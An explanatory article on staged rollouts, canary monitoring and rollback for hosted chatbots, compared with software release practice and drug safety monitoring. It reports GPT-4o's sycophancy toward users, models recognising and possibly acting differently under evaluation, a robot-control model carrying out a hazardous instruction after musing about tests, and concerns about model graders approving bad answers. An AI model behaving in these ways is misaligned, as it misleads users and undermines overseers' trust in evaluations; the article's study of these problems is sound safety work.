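# Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback of chatbots built on frontier language models

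## What is a staged rollout of a chatbot, and why is testing before release not enough?

In a staged rollout, the developer releases a new version of a chatbot to progressively larger groups of users. After watching how the version behaves with one group, the developer expands the release, keeps it at its current size or reverses it. The method suits hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on computers the developer controls, because the developer can choose which version answers each user. It does not suit models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

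Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models.

### What counts as a release

A chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, filters, tools and memory. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Filters are separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends layering them around a safety-trained model, since each safeguard fails some of the time. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and memory carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. A developer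 can change any of these parts without changing the others.

In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version turned sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault mainly to training, and so to the weights, but adds that memory made the behaviour worse in some cases. The company's first remedy was a change to the system prompt.

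Behaviour can also drift while the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tracked misbehaviour rates, meaning the share of replies that show a defined unwanted behaviour, across several ChatGPT models. The rate for a typical behaviour varied more within the life of one model than between that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of the variation, though the study did not separate out their effect. A developer who stages new models but sends prompt edits to everyone at once therefore leaves a large gap in the staged rollout, because a change to any part of the chatbot is a release. OpenAI drew much the same lesson ("There's no such thing as a 'small' launch") from the GPT-4o update.

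### The usual stages

The sequence begins with offline tests, in which the new version answers stored prompts. Staff then use it for ordinary work and conversation. Next come invited testers, including volunteers and "red teamers", specialists who try to provoke bad behaviour. After that, the developer sends the new version a small share of live traffic, then larger shares, and finally all of it. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of engineering practices, notes that the new version runs alongside the old one during such a phased deployment. This lets the developer compare the two versions and return users to the old one if necessary.

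In a staged rollout, a cohort is the group of users who have the new version at a given stage. A canary, named after the birds miners carried to detect gas, is a small share of live traffic sent to the new version to compare it with the old one before wider release. An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. Canaries and A/B tests overlap in practice, but a canary is meant to catch faults before they spread, while product teams mostly run A/B tests to learn which version people prefer.

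Telemetry is the data a running service collects automatically, such as error counts or clicks on a thumbs-down button. A gate is a condition that a release must meet before it moves to the next stage, such as having reviewers read a thousand conversations from the current cohort. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a defined action when a measurement reaches a threshold. For example, the rollout might pause if replies encouraging self-harm became twice as common as under the old version. Rollback means returning users to an earlier version.

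OpenAI's process in spring 2025 followed this outline. The company ran offline evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model at length ("vibe checks"), ran safety evaluations, and commissioned red teaming for frontier models. It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Measurements of hallucination (confident invention) and deception were used more to track progress. After the company decided to launch the GPT-4o update, the rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day, which left almost no time to learn from the first users before the update reached the rest.

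### Why tests before release miss failures

Tests cover the failures that somebody thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. The offline results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025), a philosophical study of AI research in real settings, argues more generally that standard benchmarks may target known capabilities and overlook unknown ones.

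Testing before release can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, that failure would occur about 50 times a week.

Test prompts also differ from what people type in practice. In 2022 OpenAI found that existing academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, and others were written in a style that real users seldom adopt. Real conversations are also unrepresentative if testers pick only the difficult ones. Williams and colleagues examined how well results on a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave predicted behaviour after release. Among behaviours whose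 frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such prompts are useful for stress tests but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet a problem. The researchers got much better predictions from deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real past conversations.

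Another difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best, so the problem is likely to grow.

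Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less certain. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that refusal might be the "correct" answer to a test, then carried out the hazardous instruction. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), but Li and colleagues treat spoken awareness as a lower bound. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence about deployment than it looks. A canary release largely avoids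 this problem because its traffic is real.

Other harms take time to appear. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists slow outcomes among the reasons serious risks may come to light only after release. A test that scores single replies cannot show a user coming to depend on a chatbot over several weeks. Live experiments are usually short, and short ones are not much better. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* names the time horizon as a major difference between A/B tests and clinical trials. Staging catches slow harms only if the stages last long enough or the developer keeps monitoring the early cohorts after widening the release.

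Finally, the public uses chatbots in ways that nobody planned for. When OpenAI first sold access to its models, it prepared for political disinformation. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) recounts that staff then had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people acting out racist fantasies. Unexpected uses can also be benign in intent. In 2025, after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, though many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it. A test written the year before would have had little reason to include such conversations.

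### From GPT-2 to hosted access

Staged release of language models became a public subject in 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It built the model in four sizes, which engineers count in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and published the smallest first. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the schedule:

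| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Larger models generally wrote better text, so OpenAI used what it learned from each size to decide about the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied misuse, detection and bias, some with access to larger models under legal agreements. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums, where they found talk of misuse but little sign of anyone attempting it.

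People still dispute whether OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was justified. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published years later, attributes it to an outdated view, in which AI would arrive in one sudden jump and today's systems deserved "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. The record of low misuse cannot settle the dispute, because we would expect little misuse both if the danger was small and if the delay worked. The delay did not fully restrict access, since students elsewhere rebuilt the model and one group published its version.

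OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. Anyone could download each model once it was out, so no stage could be reversed. The smaller models also gave imperfect evidence of how the larger ones would behave. Mollen notes that larger models may show abilities that smaller ones lacked, though researchers disagree about how real these jumps in ability are.

OpenAI switched to staging by audience with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the weights private and let approved customers send text to the model through a hosted service, at first in a private beta (a trial by invitation). OpenAI (2020) said it felt safer to "broaden access over time" than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access later. The company dropped the waiting list in the service's second year. Modern chatbot rollouts descend from this approach, which works only while the weights stay private.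 Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The argument over learning from the public

OpenAI's policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release systems step by step, learn from how people use them, and let society adjust along the way. Testing before release is not enough if real use reveals failures that tests miss, because a developer that never deploys will never find them. In an example from 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model designed for long, unattended tasks, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards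 and then restored limited use. Such lessons may not last, as OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Critics object that a staged rollout amounts to experimenting on people who did not agree to it. Medicine has had codes for research on human subjects since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that generative AI has no comparable checks. Mollen points out that people may not know they are in a trial, and can hardly opt out if their employer or a government office runs it. Mollen adds that companies often face no ethics review, and that the risks may fall on the communities with the least protection. Ordinary A/B tests fit this description. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* observes that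 social media users in such tests give no consent and rarely learn that a test took place.

One reply is that a release to everyone is also an experiment, only larger and without a comparison group. The same review cites work by Meyer and colleagues on the "A/B illusion", in which people object to a randomised comparison of two acceptable policies, yet accept either policy when someone imposes it on everyone. This reply answers the complaint about comparison but not the one about consent. It also assumes that both versions are acceptable, which a developer does not yet know about a new model.

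The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose work Mollen discusses, offers a better reply. He argues that small-scale, closely monitored exposure limits harm, reveals it earlier and makes it easier to correct. Mollen doubts that it makes harm easier to correct, because engineers cannot redesign a language model in response to one bad outcome as they would a toaster; at best they can recall it. But recalling a hosted chatbot is a real remedy. Van de Poel's reply therefore holds up well for harms that appear early but poorly for harms that take months to appear.

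Staging strengthens the case for learning from use, since each failure affects fewer people, but it only partly answers the objection. One per cent of 500 million users is still five million people, and most of them will not know that they went first. Volunteers can consent, but they differ from the general public, so a developer that relies on them learns less about everyone else. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering report. People also have to be able to withdraw their consent. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the public needs a way to raise problems collectively once a system is in use. A developer could also let individual users decline the new version for as long as the old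 one is still running.

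## How do software companies release changes gradually, and what carries over to chatbots?

Large online services change constantly, and those changes cause most of their failures. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorted thousands of internal reports on outages between 2010 and 2017 by trigger. New code triggered 37% of the outages, new configuration 31% and hardware 2%. Configuration means the settings, lists and limits that a running program reads, which engineers can change without touching the code. Gradual release limits the damage from a bad change of either kind, and companies such as Google and Netflix have automated much of the process.

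### Flags, traffic splitting and a fair comparison

A feature flag is a switch that turns one part of a program on or off. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's handbook on running reliable services, recommends flags because they separate installing code from activating it. A company can install a version with five new features, all switched off, and then turn them on one at a time. If one causes problems, engineers can switch it off without switching off the others.

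Traffic splitting controls how many people a change reaches. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, sends a chosen share of them to the new version. Slides from QCon New York (2015), a software conference, show how Netflix split traffic among 100 servers. Of these, 88 kept running the old version, 6 ran the new one as the canary, and 6 ran the old one as a control.

The separate control is useful even though 88 servers are already running the old version, because a newly started server has empty caches (stores of recent results) and may be slow for a while, whatever code it runs. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips present a canary tool that Google and Netflix built together and opened to everyone in 2018. Kayenta compares the canary with a fresh copy of the old version that starts at the same time and gets the same amount of traffic, so any remaining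 difference is more likely to come from the change.

A simpler method is to replace the old version everywhere and compare today's figures with yesterday's. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against this because time is one of the biggest sources of variation. After a Monday release, for example, engineers would compare a working day with a weekend.

Engineers also have to decide what to compare. Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For an ordinary web service, failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without harming users. Operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or turn it off.

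### A canary at 1% of traffic

Suppose an online shop receives a million requests an hour and aims to answer 99.9% of them successfully over 30 days. It will receive 720 million requests in that time, so it can fail 720,000 and still meet its target. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. It lets them take some risk with new releases, but a team that has used it up will usually stop releasing features until the service is reliable again.

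Suppose the new version has a defect that makes 20% of requests fail, the figure in Google's example. Releasing it to everyone would cause 200,000 failures an hour and use up the budget in 3.6 hours (ignoring ordinary background errors). With 1% of traffic, the canary gets 10,000 requests an hour and fails 2,000 of them. This raises the error rate of the whole service by only 0.2 percentage points, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise. The shop therefore has to track errors separately for each version, so that engineers can easily see the difference between the canary and the control, which has almost no errors on its own 10,000 requests an hour.

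Kayenta works as part of Spinnaker, a system for automating releases, and reads each metric from both the canary and the control. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends at least 50 readings per metric, so if Kayenta takes one reading a minute, an hour is enough for one verdict. The guide suggests starting with three hourly verdicts. For each metric, Kayenta applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which pools the readings from both groups, ranks them by size, and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Kayenta then labels the metric "Pass", "High" or "Low". The score for a group of metrics is the share that pass, according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*.

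If the shop tracks ten metrics in one group and only the error rate is rated High, the canary scores 90. Under Spinnaker's suggested settings, a score below 75 stops the canary at once, but the final score must reach 95 to pass. The faulty version therefore runs for two more hours and fails only at the end, after 6,000 failed requests. If the engineers had marked the error rate as critical, the High rating would have reduced the score to zero and stopped the canary after the first hour, with 2,000 failed requests. The result therefore depends largely on whether someone decides beforehand which failures should stop a release regardless of the average score.

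A passing score widens the release, a marginal score can prompt human review, and a failing score triggers a rollback. Google recommends relying on the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, while the canary is small, and adding subtler metrics as the release grows.

Each stage also needs a waiting period, often called soak or bake time. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight can miss them. But Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A team that follows this advice and releases every day cannot let each canary run for a week.

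There is little public evidence on how many failures gradual release prevents. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Waze is assessing its own practice, and even if the estimate is right, the other three quarters of incidents need other defences.

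### Two changes that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. The company released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out frequent "content" updates, files that defined the suspicious behaviour the software should detect. Once these passed an automatic check, the company sent them to customers without a staged rollout.

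At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, one such file began to crash the machines that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet loaded it. Microsoft had to publish manual repair instructions, and hundreds of its engineers helped customers restore their systems.

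The cause was a small mismatch between a definition file, which specified 21 input values, and the program, which supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody had noticed because, in the tests and in every earlier update of this type, the 21st field contained a wildcard that matched anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The automatic check was also written for 21 values. CrowdStrike says it trusted the new update partly because several earlier ones had worked. A canary would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, since a machine crashed the next time Windows sent the relevant kind of notification. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and now releases updates to successive "rings" of customers, with a waiting period between rings.

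Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its bot-detection system reads a file of traits, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it past a limit of 200 traits and crashed the software that read it. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31 UTC, within minutes of the first errors, but engineers did not restore a good copy of the file until 14:30. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, attributes part of the delay to the way the database change was made. Cloudflare was making that change gradually but did not stage the release of the file, so the whole network received a good file after some runs and a bad one after others. The network kept recovering and failing again,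 which led the engineers to suspect an attack.

On 5 December another instant configuration change took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to an inconsistency in how the company released changes. New software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could reverse a bad release automatically. Configuration changes, by contrast, reached the whole world in seconds. By 2026 Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a tool that gives configuration the same gradual release, health checks and automatic rollback. The company now expects a repeat of the November change to affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system catches it.

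Both companies had a reason to release quickly. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and Cloudflare made its December change to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability. A delay of several hours is harmful when attackers are already at work. Cloudflare nevertheless concluded that near-instant release, though often useful, is "rarely necessary". Engineers can keep a fast release route for emergencies without using it for every routine change.

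A chatbot's system prompt is configuration in this sense, since a developer can replace it without training a new model or shipping new code. A one-line edit can look harmless and still cause failures, as CrowdStrike's file did. Tools for staging such edits already exist. Spinnaker's *Canary Overview* notes that canaries can test configuration as well as code. Developers face the same tension over speed, because a prompt edit is often the quickest remedy for a misbehaving model. OpenAI used one in its first response to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

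### What carries over to chatbots

Software companies' tools for splitting traffic work almost unchanged for hosted chatbots. A load balancer can send 1% of users to a new model, and a feature flag can turn on memory or a new tool for only some users. *Experimentation in Generative AI*, by Akinci and Chiu, describes Microsoft teams using controlled experiments to choose among models, prompts and settings. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't split or see the traffic to copies that other people run.

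Splitting traffic between versions requires more care with conversations than with web pages. Google warns about a user whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control. The canary's answer may change what the user asks next, and so disturb the control group, which is meant to show normal behaviour. In a chatbot this would happen all the time, because the model's input for each new reply includes its earlier ones. A developer should therefore assign each conversation to a single version, and preferably each user if the chatbot remembers users between conversations.

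Google advises that a canary for slow jobs, such as video encoding, should last at least as long as one job. This also fits chatbots better than its advice for web pages. A coding session might take an afternoon, but it is hard to say when the job ends for someone who talks to a chatbot about their marriage every evening.

Error monitoring carries over poorly to chatbots. A failing web server usually returns an error code, which a program can count, but a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice returns the same success code as one that gives good advice, and may respond just as quickly. If OpenAI had judged the sycophantic GPT-4o update only on errors and response times, the update could have received a perfect score of 100.

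Brendan Burns leads part of Microsoft's cloud business and co-founded Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (2025), he told a conference of reliability engineers that releases of models and prompts rarely produce a clear "working" or "broken" signal. Any change may improve some responses and worsen others, so engineers have to judge the overall effect across many different inputs.

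Burns's team, which built an assistant for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, had language models write tens of thousands of test cases and grade the results. TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* reports that one listener asked how the team stopped the models from "cheating", either by approving bad answers or by writing only questions they could already handle. Burns replied that models have no motive to write tests they know are bad, but another participant disputed this. Even without a motive to cheat, a model that does not recognise flattery as a fault will pass flattering answers, which is a good reason for the human evaluation that Burns also called for.

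An average score can hide a serious problem, as the online shop example showed. An update that improved thousands of coding answers but encouraged self-harm in a handful of conversations would look like progress on average. Chatbot developers can guard against this by adopting Kayenta's idea of critical metrics and naming a few behaviours that stop a release whatever the overall score. These behaviours are harder to count than error codes because a person or a program has to read the replies. Most are also far rarer than a defect that affects one request in five, so detecting them requires a larger first group of users or a longer wait.

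### Quality regressions at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was already testing infrastructure changes on small canary groups when three faults got past these tests in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces all three to the systems that run the models rather than to new weights.

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Fix deployed on 4 September, reaching Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
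| A bad setting put stray characters, such as Thai script, into English answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back between 4 and 12 September |

More people noticed the problem than the small percentages suggest. About 30% of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so after one misrouted request, a user's follow-up messages were likely to be misrouted too. Keeping each user on one server helps companies compare versions cleanly, but here it concentrated the harm on the same users.

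CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing fault, largely because the fault was hard to diagnose. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints seemed random. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. A canary for that change would have helped only if it had measured the quality of answers, since the misrouted requests still got replies.

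Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and committed to running quality checks continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Anthropic already had canary groups, and these measures address the main weakness, which was the lack of a signal that something was wrong.

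Claude Code had another run of trouble in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
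- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other prompt edits, this made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

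Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression from the length limit. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop. The deletion bug was hard to find because two unrelated experiments were running at the time, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions when staff tried to reproduce it. Google advises against overlapping canaries because they can cause this kind of confusion.

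Anthropic now puts every change to Claude Code's system prompt through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and more of its staff will use the same build as the public. The company also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". But somebody must first suspect that a change could make the model worse, and Anthropic might not have suspected this of deleting old reasoning, which it meant as a way to save time and money. Cloudflare's rule is safer because it stages configuration changes by default for the products that handle customer traffic, so nobody has to guess in advance which changes are dangerous.

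Users objected to the silence as well as the faults. Some told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) thought it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and asked Anthropic to at least announce such changes. Another worried about automated work, where no one is watching to notice and correct a drop in quality. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where to install content updates, and offers release notes. A chatbot developer could do much the same for prompt edits, at least for businesses whose processes depend on how a particular version behaves.

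## How are drugs watched after approval, and what carries over to chatbots?

A canary release can catch a fault that appears within hours. Some drugs do harm that takes months to appear and looks like ordinary illness, so medicine has developed slower ways to monitor drugs in use, known as pharmacovigilance. This is the closest precedent for detecting harms that a short chatbot rollout would miss, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

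### Trials as growing cohorts

A drug company tests a new drug first on animals and then on increasingly large groups of people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease, first in perhaps a few hundred and then in up to several thousand. The company sends the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug may go on sale. Any trials after approval are phase IV.

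The phases resemble the stages of a rollout, except that an outside body controls the most important gate. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that this changes how companies behave. A company runs more tests because the regulator is likely to want more evidence than the company itself would. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will have other drugs to submit later. OpenAI didn't need an outside body's approval to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

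Trials still miss a good deal. Most trials that decide an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies before approval rarely exceed 3,000 participants. Even if none of the 3,000 suffers a particular harm, its true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000. Trials also tend to leave out the very young, the very old and people with several illnesses, many of whom will take the drug later.

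Regulators therefore often ask for further studies after approval, but companies do not always carry them out. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies. Unless somebody checks, chatbot developers will probably be no better at keeping promises to study their products after launch.

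Harm from drugs is often discovered after approval. In a 2017 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one safety event (Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker's report on the study for the news site ecancer.

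Events were more common among psychiatric drugs, and among drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated procedure or close to a deadline. This does not prove that haste caused the events, since drugs approved under these conditions may differ in other ways. The study counted FDA actions, so it leaves out harms that nobody noticed.

### Reports from doctors and patients

After approval, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide injured thousands of babies. The United States keeps its reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Drug makers must report to it, but reporting is voluntary for health workers and patients, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. A typical report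 describes the patient, the reaction, the dose, the batch number and any other drugs the patient was taking. A shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, gives each reaction a standard name so that analysts can count reports from different hospitals together.

Regulators can also ask people to pay closer attention to new drugs. In the European Union, an inverted black triangle in a drug's leaflet means the drug is under additional monitoring, and the leaflet encourages people to report suspected side effects. New active substances usually carry the triangle for five years.

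To find patterns in the reports, analysts check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which the Yellow Card scheme uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Suppose analysts want to know whether a drug harms the liver. Each letter stands for a number of reports:

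| | Liver harm | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

Liver harm accounts for 5% of the reports about this drug (20 of 400) and 1% of those about all other drugs (500 of 50,000), so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. At the other drugs' rate, this drug would have four liver reports instead of 20.

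*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* applies typical thresholds for a safety signal, requiring at least three cases and a PRR of at least 2. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, must be at least 4, and the 95% confidence interval for the PRR must lie above 1. The liver example easily meets these thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 62 and an interval from 3.2 to 7.7.

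A safety signal is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the drug caused the harm. For example, doctors may prescribe this drug mainly to people who already have liver disease. Publicity can also inflate the ratio. If a television programme prompted doctors to report 20 more liver cases, the PRR would rise to 9.5 even though the drug had not changed.

Under-reporting does less damage if it is even across drugs and reactions. If doctors always report one reaction in ten, the counts shrink but the PRR stays the same. In practice, people report some reactions far more readily than others. Suppose patients sent in another 600 reports about this drug, all of them about nausea. Liver harm would fall to 2% of the drug's reports and the PRR to 2, although the number of patients with liver damage had not changed.

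FAERS also does not record how many people take each drug, so *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* warns against using analyses based on ratios like the PRR to estimate risk. The PRR would be 5 whether the 20 liver reports came from 10,000 patients, which would mean at least one case in 500, or from 10 million, which could mean one in 500,000.

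*New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* concludes that researchers have not verified the vast majority of signals published from such analyses. A doctor can check a suspected reaction in one patient by stopping the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, and occasionally by giving it again to see whether it returns. To check a signal across a whole population, researchers need to know about the people who took the drug and stayed well, and spontaneous reports leave them out.

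Active surveillance fills this gap. The FDA's Sentinel System searches insurance claims and electronic health records, which cover both people who fell ill and people who stayed well. Analysts can use these records to calculate how often a harm occurs and to find harms that no doctor reported.

### From a changed label to withdrawal

When a safety signal is confirmed, the regulator can choose among responses of increasing severity. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* counted these responses for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020. The count had no category for restricted distribution.

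| Response | What it does | Cancer drugs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Safety communication | Alerts doctors and the public | 4 |
| New warning on the label | Adds a risk or precaution to the prescribing information | 33 |
| Boxed warning | Gives a grave risk the most prominent place on the label | 6 |
| Restricted distribution | Limits the drug to people who meet set conditions | not counted |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Takes the drug off the market | 2 |

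Of the 52 drugs, 36 had at least one of these actions, and the first came after a median of 2.2 years. Most were changes to the label. A chatbot developer can similarly notify users, limit who may use a feature, or do a full rollback. But a drug label works largely because a doctor reads it and decides whether the drug suits the patient. Most chatbot users have no such adviser, so a warning in the interface will probably achieve less.

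The painkiller Vioxx shows how slowly a regulator can move through these responses. Merck began selling it in the United States in 1999. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment. About 80 million people worldwide had taken Vioxx by the time it was withdrawn.

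Spontaneous reports are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. A chatbot version that made depression slightly more likely would be just as hard to detect from complaints. Finding the effect would require comparing its users with similar people who had not used that version, over a long enough period.

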